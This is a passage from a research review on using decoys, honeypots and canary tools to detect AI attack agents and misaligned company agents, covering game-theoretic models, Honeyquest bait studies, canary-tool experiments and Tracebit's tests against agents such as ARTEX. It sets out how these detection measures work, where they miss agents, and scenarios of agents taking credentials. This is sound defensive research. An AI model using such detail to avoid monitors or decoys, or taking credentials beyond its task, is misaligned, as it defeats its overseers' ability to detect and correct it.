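This makes a clean record ambiguous. An agent that has no use for the password (*V* = 0) never takes it, and neither does an agent that could use it but estimates that *p* is above its threshold. A developer could try to tell them apart by varying how suspicious the decoy looks, since only the second agent should take the most convincing version. This test fails if the second agent's threshold is so low that *p* stays above it even for that version.

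### How much a response reveals

A decoy is also more useful if different agents respond to it differently. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, propose a measure of this, which they call discriminative power. They use it to design traps that reveal which model and harness an intruder is running. A "gate" in their terms is any action an agent can take on the target, such as a login attempt, and its inputs are whatever the agent supplies, such as a username. The discriminative power of a gate *g* is

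δ(*g*) = the average, over pairs of different agent configurations, of TV(first agent's inputs, second agent's inputs).

TV is the total variation distance between two probability distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two agents' probabilities for each possible input. It is 0 if the agents behave identically and 1 if their inputs never overlap.

Suppose a honeypot asks for a username. Agent X enters "admin" 70% of the time, "root" 20% and "test" 10%. Agent Y enters "admin" 20% of the time, "root" 70% and "test" 10%. The probabilities differ by 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the distance is 0.5. A defender who considers X and Y equally likely can guess X after "admin", guess Y after "root" and toss a coin after "test". The defender will be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% without seeing the username.

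The average, δ, can be above zero even when a decoy cannot separate two of the agents. For example, if a third agent, Z, behaves exactly like X, the username can never separate them, but the three distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so δ is still 0.33.

The measure also does not account for how common each kind of agent is. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, 90% of hostile sessions and 1% of legitimate ones touch one decoy, while 30% and 0.001% touch another. If a gate records only whether a session touches the decoy, the first decoy scores 0.89 for separating hostile sessions from legitimate ones. The second scores only 0.30, although its alerts are far more likely to be correct. A high δ helps a defender identify the model behind an attack already under way, but it is a poor guide to which decoy will best reveal rare misbehaviour.

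Calculating δ exactly would require knowing every agent's full range of responses, which Pasquini and colleagues consider probably intractable. Instead, they run simulated attacks and ask another AI agent to tell the recordings of those attacks apart.

### How many decoys to plant

Research on how many decoys to use mostly relies on game theory, the study of what each side should do when each anticipates the other. *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) models a defender who can disguise honeypots as normal machines or normal machines as honeypots. Carroll and Grosu look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own strategy alone.

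Pawlick and Zhu adapt this game. In their example, the attacker gains 15 from attacking a real machine and loses 22 from attacking a honeypot, so the attacker attacks every machine when the share of honeypots is below a threshold of 15/37, or about 40.5%, and none when it is above. The defender loses 10 when the attacker compromises a real machine, gains 5 from observing an attack on a honeypot and gains 1 when a real machine survives. At 40% honeypots, the defender's average payoff per machine is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4. At 41% it rises to about +0.6. Adding more honeypots brings no further gain because the attacker has already stopped attacking.

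An attacker who can sometimes recognise honeypots is harder to deter. Pawlick and Zhu give the attacker a test that flags 80% of disguised machines but also 50% of undisguised ones. A network with 50% honeypots no longer keeps this attacker out, and the defender's average result falls from 0.5 to about −2. Between roughly 30% and 40% honeypots, however, the test benefits both sides, because the attacker spares some machines instead of attacking them all. The spared machines probably include real ones that the test wrongly flags.

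*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the best share of honeypots lies at a point where the attacker's behaviour changes. In the paper's game, machines look either busy or quiet. The defender cannot change how busy the real machines are, but chooses how many honeypots to add and how often they look busy.

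When half the real machines in the example are busy, the defender does best if honeypots make up about 28% of all machines, or 39 for every 100 real ones, with roughly a third of the honeypots looking busy. Just above that share, the attacker leaves quiet machines alone and attacks busy ones 80% of the time. The defender's average loss per real machine falls from 30 without honeypots to about 18. When 85% of the real machines are busy, the best share is about 19%, but the attacker still attacks everything and the loss falls only from 37 to 33.5.

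These percentages depend on payoffs chosen for illustration, so none is a target for a real network. Honeytokens also cost far less than fake servers, which makes a high share of decoys easier to afford.

A company trying to catch its own misaligned agent may not want a high share of decoys, though. Scaring the agent off protects the real assets, but the company doesn't learn that the agent is misaligned. Suppose a network holds 1,000 real passwords, and an agent with a threshold of 10% knows the share of decoys but cannot tell which passwords are decoys. The agent will still use passwords if there are up to about 110 decoys. At 110, if it uses ten passwords at random, it has about a 65% chance of using at least one decoy. With only 20 decoys, the chance is about 18%, and with 200, the agent doesn't use any passwords.

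### How tempting to make them

*Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) examines how valuable a honeypot should look. In its example, a network has two real servers, worth 4 and 3, and a honeypot that appears to be worth 5. A naive attacker chooses the honeypot. An attacker who knows that one of the three is a honeypot may suspect the one that looks most valuable and attack the server worth 4 instead.

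They then calculate the best strategies for networks with five real servers, worth 1 to 4 each, and up to five honeypots. The defender should choose the honeypots' apparent values at random, favouring high values and mixing in lower ones as the number of honeypots grows. If every honeypot looks like the most valuable server, adding more than one gains the defender almost nothing. By the same reasoning, a company planting fake credentials should include some ordinary database passwords as well as administrator keys. If the attacker can run a few imperfect tests before attacking, the best strategy shifts back towards honeypots that look most valuable.

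### Whether to announce them

In Pawlick and Zhu's game, the defender gains nothing by labelling individual machines, because it labels real machines and honeypots in the same way and the attacker therefore ignores the labels. According to *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017), such games have no equilibrium in which the labels separate real machines from honeypots, because the defender never wants to reveal which is which.

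A general announcement that decoys exist can still raise *p* for every asset, including the real ones. Rowe and colleagues propose making ordinary machines look like honeypots to scare attackers away. They argue that just spreading stories about such "fake honeypots" would bring some of the benefit. The disguise works best on 10% of machines or fewer. At 10%, attackers gain from checking whether an apparent honeypot is really an ordinary machine only if the check takes less than about half a minute. If half the machines or more were disguised, attackers would find it worth checking.

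The threshold suggests which agents an announcement would affect. Raising *p* from 5% to 15% stops an agent with *V* = 10 and *C* = 90 but makes no difference to one with *V* = 10 and *C* = 1. Experiments are needed to establish whether agents respond to warnings in this way. If they do, an announcement suits a company that mainly wants to protect its assets, but makes it harder for a company to find out whether it has a misaligned agent.

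### Assumptions that fail for language models

Much of this work assumes a well-informed attacker. Xu and colleagues assume that both sides know the share of honeypots, and Píbil and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how many there are. An AI intruder in an unfamiliar network knows neither. Its estimate of *p* comes from its training, its instructions and what it sees, and may be far from the true share. Xu and colleagues prove that players who keep adjusting to each other's past moves can reach the equilibrium, but this took about 10,000 rounds in one of their simulations, and a real intruder may meet a particular defender only once.

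The assumptions about payoffs are also doubtful. Píbil and colleagues treat the attacker's gain as exactly the defender's loss. In *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games*, Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019) call this unrealistic, and they say the same of assuming that the defender knows the attacker's preferences perfectly. A company's own agents may have little conflict with it, since an agent that borrows a password to finish a software build has the same goal as the company.

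A language model may not weigh stable values of *p*, *V* and *C*. In 25% of the runs in which Pasquini and colleagues' traps prompted the agent for its model's name, it gave both the true name and a false one. That does not look like a settled policy on concealment, although in some of these runs the agent may simply have kept trying names because the traps rejected many of the false ones.

The recognition–action gap, in which an agent identifies a decoy and attacks it anyway, may arise because the agent loses nothing by being detected or because its stated suspicion has little influence on its next action. An experimenter could test this by telling the agent that detection will end its task. If the agent takes the consequences of detection into account, it should then avoid the decoys it suspects and keep attacking the others. If its suspicion has little influence on its actions, the warning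 should affect its behavior toward both kinds of decoy about equally.

To allow for attackers who do not calculate carefully, Rowe and colleagues replace the threshold with a probability of giving up, which rises as the attack becomes a worse bet. In this version, even a cautious agent sometimes takes a bad bet. If it does so a quarter of the time and its choices are independent, five decoys that are bad bets have about a 76% chance of catching it at least once.

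Píbil and colleagues' solution also helps against erratic opponents, because it limits the defender's expected loss whatever the attacker does. But it doesn't use anything the defender knows about the attacker's habits. If tests show that a particular model nearly always opens a file called "credentials", the defender would do better to put the bait there than to place it at random.

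## Experiments that show models and people the same bait

To find out whether AI models take bait more readily than people, researchers have to show both the same decoys. Two teams have done this with a questionnaire called Honeyquest, which one gave to security specialists in 2024 and the other to language models in 2026. The recognition–action gap comes from the 2026 study.

### The questionnaire

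*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) tests decoys with a questionnaire, which avoids building a working network around each one. Each of its 174 questions is a text snapshot of something an attacker might see while exploring a web application, such as a list of files or the headers a server returns. Participants can mark any line as something to exploit or as a trap to avoid, or leave it unmarked. In a file list, marking a line to exploit means the participant would like to open the file or attack it in some way.

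Eighty of the snapshots are harmless, and 23 contain a genuine weakness, such as an outdated version of the server software. The other 71 contain a decoy, sometimes along with a genuine weakness. The decoys include a file named "passwords.txt" and a fake access token for developers. A participant takes the bait if they place an exploit mark on a decoy line, even if they also mark other lines.

Twelve of the 47 participants played in hacking competitions, and the other 35 were security professionals. All knew that some snapshots contained traps. They took the bait in 37% of their answers to decoy snapshots and marked it as a trap in 15%. When a snapshot contained a real weakness, they marked it for exploitation 44% of the time.

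They also placed an exploit mark somewhere on 44% of the harmless snapshots. This isn't directly comparable with the 37%, because a harmless snapshot has many lines they might mark, while a decoy is usually a single line. It does show that people marked freely, and some said afterwards that they thought it better to mark too much than too little.

Participants split almost evenly over the most obvious bait, "passwords.txt", with 46% of answers marking it for exploitation and 49% marking it as a trap. By contrast, they placed 151 exploit marks and no trap marks on ".bash_history", a file that records the commands a user has typed. Those files came from the ordinary home directories that the researchers had used as raw material, and nobody had planted them as bait.

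Kahlhofer and colleagues also tested whether decoys distract attackers from real targets. They took snapshots with a real weakness, added a decoy to a copy of each, and compared how the same person answered the two versions. In 216 comparisons, people marked the weakness 87 times without the decoy and 68 times with it, a fall of 22%. The test covered only five kinds of decoy, two of which, both fake headers, had a statistically significant effect individually.

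### The same snapshots for 21 models

Prinos, Brush and Denton, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai, gave the 174 snapshots to 21 language models in *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026). The company's white paper on the study, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), reports 10,962 decisions, which equals 21 × 174 × 3, so each model apparently answered every snapshot three times. The models ranged from large commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to small open-weight models tuned for security work.

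The models took the bait about twice as often as people did, and the difference held for every kind of snapshot.

| Snapshot | Bait taken by models | Bait taken by people |
|---|---|---|
| File lists | 82% | 42% |
| Web server configuration files | 87% | 54% |
| Headers returned by a server | 84% | 36% |
| Requests sent to a server | 70% | 30% |
| All decoy snapshots | 78.5% | 37% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were also better at finding genuine weaknesses, which they marked 77.6% of the time, compared with 44% for people.

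Decoys did not reliably divert the models. The models marked the genuine weakness 9.9% more often when the snapshot contained a decoy, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Horizon3.ai concludes that a company should use decoys to detect AI intruders and assume that any intruder that takes the bait is still attacking the real target.

That advice is prudent, but the questionnaire is a weak test of diversion because a model can mark two lines as easily as one. In a real network, an agent that spends time or some of its limited steps on a fake server has less left for the real one, and it may trigger an alarm and be stopped before it gets there.

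The white paper also doesn't report how often the models marked the 80 harmless snapshots, which people did in 44% of their answers. That figure is needed to check how selective the models were. They marked decoys and genuine weaknesses at almost the same rate, 78.5% and 77.6%, and an attacker who marked eight lines out of ten at random would get about the same results. The models were probably more selective than that, but if they marked nearly all the harmless snapshots too, much of their apparent gullibility and apparent skill would come from marking more lines than people did.

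Even a very selective attacker could mark both decoys and genuine weaknesses. Kahlhofer and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably tell the two apart by reading a snapshot, because the difference often lies in how the system behind it works. An attacker usually has to try exploiting an old-looking server to learn whether it is vulnerable. The researchers' labels record how they designed each snapshot.

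### The recognition–action gap

Prinos, Brush and Denton also read the reasoning the models wrote with their answers. When a model voiced suspicion of a trap, it still attacked the trap 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. In the remaining cases, it presumably left the line unmarked. One model wrote "This is an obvious honeypot" about a "passwords.txt" file, then marked the file for exploitation.

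Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and took the bait 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in only 10% and took the bait 68% of the time. Across all 21 models, the correlation between mentioning a trap and taking the bait was +0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Horizon3.ai infers that knowing whether a model recognizes a trap is essentially no help in predicting whether it will resist it.

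The correlation can't support so strong a conclusion. It compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a particular model is more careful when it is suspicious. It is also imprecise because it covers only 21 models, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and +0.5.

The 73.4% figure is more relevant to the question. The models took the bait in 78.5% of all encounters, so they were somewhat less likely to take it after voicing suspicion. How much less depends on how often they were suspicious. If they voiced suspicion in half the encounters, they must have taken the bait in about 84% of the others, a difference of about ten percentage points. That is a small effect for a model that has just called something a trap.

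It is also unclear what counted as recognition. Apart from the password file, the white paper quotes three pieces of reasoning, and none clearly shows a model attacking a line it believed to be a trap:

- Kimi K2.5 called lines 11 and 12 of a snapshot honeypot-style canaries and then attacked line 10, which it took for a real server address. It was suspicious of the wrong lines.
- Claude Opus 4.7 thought that a very old version of Apache, a common web server program, might be "a honeypot banner, but worth probing". In Kahlhofer and colleagues' design, that version number is a genuine weakness. If the snapshot also held a decoy, it was on another line.
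- Claude Opus 4.8 wrote "Nothing here is shaped like deliberate bait" just before it took the bait. This is a plain failure to recognise a trap, although a count based on words such as "bait" would have scored it as recognition.

The white paper doesn't explain whether the 73.4% counts only cases where the model suspected the same line it attacked. If it includes other cases, it combines two failures. A model that suspects one line and attacks another has misjudged where the trap is, and a better model might avoid that mistake. Only a model that attacks the line it suspects has failed to act on its suspicion.

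In two model families, newer versions took the bait somewhat less often. Claude Opus took it 92% of the time in version 4.6, 77% in 4.7 and 73% in 4.8. OpenAI's rate fell from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and all five took the bait far more often than people did on average. But the declines fit poorly with Horizon3.ai's claim that greater capability does not make models more resistant, and later models may be harder for defenders to catch.

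### Whether marking a line amounts to attacking it

Horizon3.ai illustrates the gap with a diagram in which a model recognises a trap, marks it for exploitation and sets off an alarm, although the study had no alarm. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) notes in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered one fixed prompt in a single turn, without tools or memory. Prinos, Brush and Denton chose this design to separate judgement from action, and call for further tests that put the models back in a harness.

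A mark also carried no penalty, so by the threshold for taking bait, a model could mark a probable trap without being inconsistent. The form had no option for "probably a trap, but worth a look". The human participants faced no penalty either, but four of them reported an urge to get the answers right and avoid mistakes. That urge may have made people more cautious than the instructions required, which could explain part of the difference between people and models.

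An agent with tools might take the bait less often or more often. It could list the directory, check when the password file was last changed, and leave it for a safer route. Or it could open every file it had marked, and many it hadn't, because a long intrusion gives it many chances to be careless. Whether an action sets off an alarm also depends on whether the decoy is triggered by being read or only by being used.

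Some evidence suggests that people's marks correspond to actions. Three of the bait file names came from an earlier field study in which researchers put the files on public file-hosting sites and recorded attempts to download them. Honeyquest's participants ranked the names in the same order as the real visitors had. The test is small, with only three files, and it supports the ranking of decoys but not the rates. The white paper reports no similar check for models.

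*Rouxii* (2026) studies an AI agent that carries out penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses). The agent first works on a test system, then answers Honeyquest-style questions about what it found there, choosing an action for each network service. This makes the questionnaire more realistic, but the answers are still statements about what the agent would do. The study also proposes that language models are susceptible to deception because they inherit human biases. Inherited biases alone would not explain why models took the bait twice as often as people.

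The trap marks were a warning to every model that decoys might be present. hrbrmstr points out that this warning did not protect the models from the bait, whereas a similar warning sharply reduced agents' success in Tracebit's live test.

Horizon3.ai has a commercial interest in the subject, and its web page for *Hacking the Hackers* also advertises NodeZero, its automated penetration-testing product. The measurements may still be right, but several descriptions in the white paper overstate the contrast with people. It claims that every model took bait more often than "the best human attackers", although the 37% is an average over all the participants' answers. It calls the participants red-teamers, meaning people paid to test systems by attacking them, while Kahlhofer and colleagues write that most of the professionals built security products. It also gives 46–66% as the rate at which people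 recognised obvious credential bait, but those numbers match the rates at which people took such bait, from 46% for "passwords.txt" to 66% for "private-key.pem".

The company advises defenders to make bait obvious and plant it everywhere. The study supports this only for agents told to look for things to attack. It gave no model a legitimate task, so it did not measure the rate of false alarms.

### Canary tools

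*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and recorded which tools they called. The agents had 12 working tools, for jobs such as searching the web, reading files and checking the weather, plus canary tools, which look useful but are wrong for the task. The canaries were meant to diagnose mistakes in reasoning, not to catch intruders, and nothing forbade the agents from calling them.

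Each working tool had six canaries, each wrong in a different way. For each kind of canary, the table gives the share of tasks in which an agent called it when it was available. The middle column averages six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the last column is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

| What is wrong with the canary | Example | Six commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B |
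|---|---|---|---|
| It boasts of power the task doesn't need | An "advanced" unit converter for turning miles into kilometres | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| It needs a login that its description omits | A "private" file reader for opening local notes | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| It handles only one fixed case | A forecast tool that covers only Mumbai | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| It returns old, stored data | A renamed web search for today's exchange rate | 2.1% | 14.4% |
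| It carries an outdated label | A 2023 news search for the latest news | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| It demands a key the agent doesn't have | A second version of the weather tool | 0.8% | 24.5% |

Some of these mistakes are debatable. Claude Opus 4.8 used the Mumbai tool when its task was to get a forecast for Mumbai.

Eight models each worked through 120 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for 8,640 runs. One condition had no canaries, one added the kinds the researchers had chosen for each task, and one added all six kinds. The tools returned realistic invented data. In early trials with obvious placeholders, the stronger models noticed that the results were fake and stopped working on the tasks, which gave them fewer chances to call a canary.

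With the chosen canaries present, the average share of an agent's tool calls that went to canaries ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger models generally had lower rates, with exceptions such as OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, whose rate of 31.1% was slightly higher than the 29.1% of the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The newer GPT-5.2 had a rate of 17.8%. Anthropic's two models had the lowest rates, so the developer's training may matter as much as general ability.

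Anand and Chattaraj also checked whether the strong models were only spotting telltale phrases. They replaced wording such as "research-grade accuracy" with plainer descriptions and ran the tasks again. The average for the three most capable commercial models barely changed, from 7.9% to 7.5%. GPT-4.1 called fewer of the reworded tools, 49.2% instead of 57.9%, probably because the boastful wording had been part of their appeal. A decoy's wording can therefore make it both more tempting and easier to spot, and this experiment could not fully separate the two effects.

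When decoy tools serve as alarms, the share of runs with at least one canary call matters more than the share of calls, because a single call sets off the alarm. Claude Opus 4.8 called a canary in 11 of its 360 runs (about 3%), and GPT-4.1 did so in 155 (43%). All these agents were trying to do honest work. Many noticed the mistake and switched to a correct tool, as Opus did in 9 of its 11 cases. Switching helped them finish the task, but the false alarm would already have gone off.

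If all 100,000 sessions in the earlier example used Opus, and the legitimate ones called a decoy tool at the same 3% rate, there would be about 3,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. The commercial models chose the "private" file reader in 9.4% of the tasks where they could, so an agent that chooses a privileged tool for an ordinary job is not necessarily misbehaving.

The commercial models made far fewer innocent calls to outdated tools and tools that require a missing key, doing so in under 1% of tasks. These tools would be a better starting point for an alarm, although even a 0.8% false-alarm rate is 80 times the 0.01% rate at which about half the alerts were real in the earlier example. Nobody has shown that a misaligned agent would call these tools. The effect of adding more canaries varied by model. With all six kinds present, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 17.8% to 11.8%, while Qwen3-8B's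 rose from 29.1% to 71.5% as it called canaries repeatedly. A company would therefore have to measure false alarms separately for each model it runs.

Two of the models appear in both this study and Horizon3.ai's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the bait in 92% of its encounters in Honeyquest, tied for the highest rate, but called a canary tool in 34 of 360 runs, about 9%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 73% and 3%. The decoys differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap suggests that a model doesn't have a fixed level of gullibility. The instructions are a likely cause. In Honeyquest, the models had to look for lines worth attacking, and a decoy looked like a good answer. Anand and Chattaraj's agents had a job to finish, and a canary usually offered them nothing that a working tool didn't. An experimenter could test this by showing the same model the same decoys, with an honest task in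 half the runs and an attacker's instructions in the other half. Comparing the two rates would also show how strongly an alert from those decoys indicates an attacker.

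## Experiments with decoys in live test networks

Researchers need a working network to see where an agent goes first and what it never looks at, since a questionnaire can record only what the agent would attack. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small network around a web service holding made-up records. Anyone with the right key can export the records, and the service has a debug page, meant to help developers find faults, that leaks the key to any visitor.

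### Decoys beside a real leak

In the first experiment, a language model with 9.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single computer, attacked the service three times. The first session had no decoys. The second added an outdated internal service and a backup file containing a fake key, both listed in the site's public index files. In the third, the internal service also returned an endless series of false leads.

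In both sessions with decoys, the model read the real key on the debug page and exported the records within six requests, without visiting a decoy. In the session without decoys, it found the key but kept trying wrong export addresses until its three minutes ran out. The only theft that failed was the one without decoys, so one session per set-up is too few to measure the effect of decoys.

Because the model never came across the decoys, these sessions don't test whether it would have recognised them. The decoys failed the first condition, that the target has to come across them. An agent that already has a working route to its goal has little reason to explore, though people who design decoys often assume that an intruder will.

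### A fake key in place of the leak

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a smaller model of 4 billion parameters. Twenty sessions kept the real leak for comparison, and the other 40 removed it. In 20 of those, the debug page no longer existed, an example of hardening (fixing weaknesses in the ordinary way). In the other 20, the page displayed a fake key, and the system blocked any client that used it.

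| Debug page | Sessions in which the agent stole records | Sessions in which the system blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Displays a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The agent was not blocked in only one session, when it read the page but sent a key that the service did not recognise. Because there were only 20 sessions, the true rate at which this agent takes the bait could plausibly be as low as 76%.

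Ghifiardi concludes that a trap has to be on the attacker's path, not beside it. That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in more than the position of the fake key. They used different models, and the second task's instructions specified which pages to search and where to export the records, which led the agent almost directly to the fake key. The second experiment also had no real key that the agent could use instead. A fairer test would close the leak in every session, keep the model and the task the same, and move only the fake key.

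Few experiments on decoys include a comparison with hardening, but this one does. Removing the page stopped every theft, so adding the fake key could not reduce thefts further. Ghifiardi therefore credits the decoy with detection but no measurable prevention. However, the design could not have shown prevention, because hardening had already removed the only weakness. Defenders of real networks rarely know all their weaknesses, so a decoy could prevent a theft there if it exposed the agent before the agent found an unfixed weakness. Testing this would require a second leak that stays open.

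### An honest agent takes the bait

A legitimate agent also took the fake key when Ghifiardi ran it alongside several agents attacking the service. It had permission to use the service and the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debug page anyway, chose the fake key over its own, and lost its access. In a later run with the larger model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and did not take it.

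Two runs are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but they show a problem with putting bait where an attacker is likely to look. The debug page was a good place for a fake key because an agent looking for access would check it, but an honest agent trying to finish its job may check it too. Tracebit says its customers' approved agents already set off decoys in real company networks.

Ghifiardi treats use of the fake key as strong but inconclusive evidence, and recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse. The test system blocked only the client that had used the key, and only for 15 minutes. In a scripted trial on Google's cloud, an alert from a honeypot led to a block within about 0.3 seconds, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

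A narrow block also leaves the rest of an attacking team with access. In one run, the system blocked three of five attacking agents between 39 and 59 seconds after showing them the fake key, and the other two kept their access. The agents stole no records in that run, mainly because all 90 export attempts went to an address that did not exist, rather than because of the decoy.

All these results come from two small models and one invented service with one planted weakness. A stronger model might find the right export address more often, and might also be more suspicious of a key on a debug page.

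### Tracebit's attacks on a cloud account

Tracebit has tested detection with stronger models and many more runs. It sells the kind of decoys it tested, which it calls canaries, and has described offensive AI agents as an "existential threat" to a business like its own. It therefore has a strong interest in finding that canaries still work.

Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, summarises 951 attack runs by ten models on a test account in Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agents started with few privileges and took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator access. In 95.9% of the runs in which an agent compromised the account, a canary warned the defender first. The median warning came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

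The 95.9% figure excludes runs in which the agent never compromised the account. Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, a page promoting the results, is less clear about this, so a reader could apply the figure to all 951 runs. Since every run was an attack, the figure also doesn't measure how often honest users or agents would touch the same canaries.

Even a reliable warning may come too late for a person to act on. The median lead time was eight minutes, which Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, considers uncomfortably little time for a security team to notice, understand and contain an attack. An automatic block like Ghifiardi's would easily finish within that time.

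The agents' instructions may explain why they ran into canaries so reliably when Ghifiardi's first agent did not. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a working paper on a July follow-up, describes a test account with about 300 resources and ten possible routes of attack. The prompt asked the agents to explore the whole account, do as much as they could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible. An agent that follows those instructions will list and open many resources, and Tracebit's canaries raise an alert when read. An intruder that wants one particular database may open far fewer. If the 951 runs used similar instructions, the 95.9% catch rate applies to thorough intruders and may be too high for focused ones.

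Building a convincing test account was also difficult. Tracebit found that agents noticed when its AWS services were fake, used footholds that earlier agents had left behind, and completed attacks that the scoring software missed. Any of these problems could distort a success rate. The company now gives each agent a fresh account and compares every new trap with a control that uses the same model, prompt and time limit.

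### Fifty-nine runs of ARTEX

ARTEX is an open-source attack program that divides an intrusion among several AI agents. Its author released it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October, after criminals and spies had used it in real intrusions, but modified copies still circulate. In November, Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reported 59 runs of one such copy with six models. An objective here is a serious success, such as reaching protected data or gaining higher privileges.

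| Model running in ARTEX | Median time to first contact with a canary | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
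| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | none |

ARTEX touched a canary in all 59 runs, so the true miss rate in this set-up is probably below about 5%. ARTEX was caught so consistently partly because it makes little effort to avoid notice. In a real intrusion that Google investigated and Tracebit cites, an ARTEX agent left 240 entries in a server's logs while trying to move from a database to the server. A defender would have to work out which of those entries mattered, whereas a canary alert shows which account touched something it had no reason to touch.

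The last two columns are harder to interpret because Tracebit had also planted nine Context Bombs, traps meant to mislead, delay or stop an agent through what it reads. ARTEX reached an objective in 11 of 59 runs here, compared with 58 of 60 without any decoys. The Context Bombs probably account for much of this drop, and some may also have led agents towards canaries.

GPT-6 Astra took three to eight times as long as the other models to touch a canary. It may have been more careful or simply slower. According to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), it reached no objective in ARTEX but had reached one in 8 of 10 runs in October, with the same nine kinds of trap in place. GLM-5.3 reached an objective more often in ARTEX (5 of 9 runs) than in October (2 of 10). A defender therefore can't predict how an intruder will behave from its model alone, because the harness may matter as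 much.

### What happened when human attackers expected decoys

Tracebit's ten-model study also tested the effect of warning agents that decoys might be present. The earlier Tularosa study gave people the same kind of warning. In that study, 139 professional red-teamers spent a day attacking identical copies of a simulated company network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results for 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

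Each network had 50 real computers. About half of the participants also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but resisted every attack. Independently, about half of the participants read that there might be deception on the network. This produced four groups, including one that read about possible deception but faced no decoys.

Both measures of progress in the table concern EternalBlue, a well-known method of breaking into Windows computers. It worked on several of the real machines.

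| Decoys present | Warned of possible deception | EternalBlue attacks on real machines, average per person | People whose screens showed a successful EternalBlue attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.87 | 14 of 34 |
| No | Yes | 3.82 | 7 of 28 |
| Yes | No | 2.90 | 10 of 29 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.87 | 7 of 29 |

By the first measure, people who faced decoys and expected them made by far the least progress. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. The last column supports this less clearly, because the two warned groups did about equally badly with or without decoys, and the differences between all four groups could be due to chance.

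The warning also changed how people treated the decoys. Warned participants set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants, and they set off about 60% more alerts over the day. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. One warned participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." This participant came to suspect every machine and mistook several real ones for decoys.

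However, warned participants were less likely to try to log in to a decoy. Only 11 of the 30 did so, either directly or through an attack that tries to log in, compared with 22 of the 30 who had no warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute the difference to slower progress, but it could also reflect caution. An alarm that responds only to login attempts would have caught about three quarters of the unwarned attackers and little more than a third of the warned ones.

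Everyone who faced decoys set off some kind of alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. But the most sensitive alert responded to any data sent to a decoy, so one scan of the whole network could trigger it. A company's own inventory software, which scans networks to list the machines on them, could also set it off.

Warning participants about decoys when there were none had no statistically significant effect. Some people in that group still blamed their failures on traps, and one reported spending most of the day on false trails, though there were none. The experiment lasted only a day and being caught had no consequences, so real intruders might react more cautiously. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues made many comparisons and left most of the non-significant ones out of the paper, which makes it more likely that some of the reported effects arose by chance.

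### Warning an AI agent

Tracebit gave AI agents a similar warning in its ten-model study. Cox reports that agents were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes after reading that they might face deception, and Brucato writes that the warning can "dramatically cut full compromise". Neither gives the size of the effect.

A year earlier, in *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, Cox (2025) asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 which of several cloud resources to attack. When reminded that one of them might be a honeypot, the model reversed its advice. This was a single exchange, but the result agrees with the later finding.

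These results seem to conflict with Honeyquest, where models chose a decoy in 78.5% of their answers to decoy snapshots even though the answer form warned them about traps. The conflict is partly due to comparing different outcomes. Honeyquest counted how often models chose a decoy, whereas Tracebit's claim about warnings concerns how far agents got. Both findings could be true of the same agent. In the Tularosa study, the warned red-teamers set off more decoy alerts than the others and still made less progress.

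Honeyquest also gave every model the warning, so it can't show that warnings fail. The models might have taken the bait even more often if the form had not mentioned traps.

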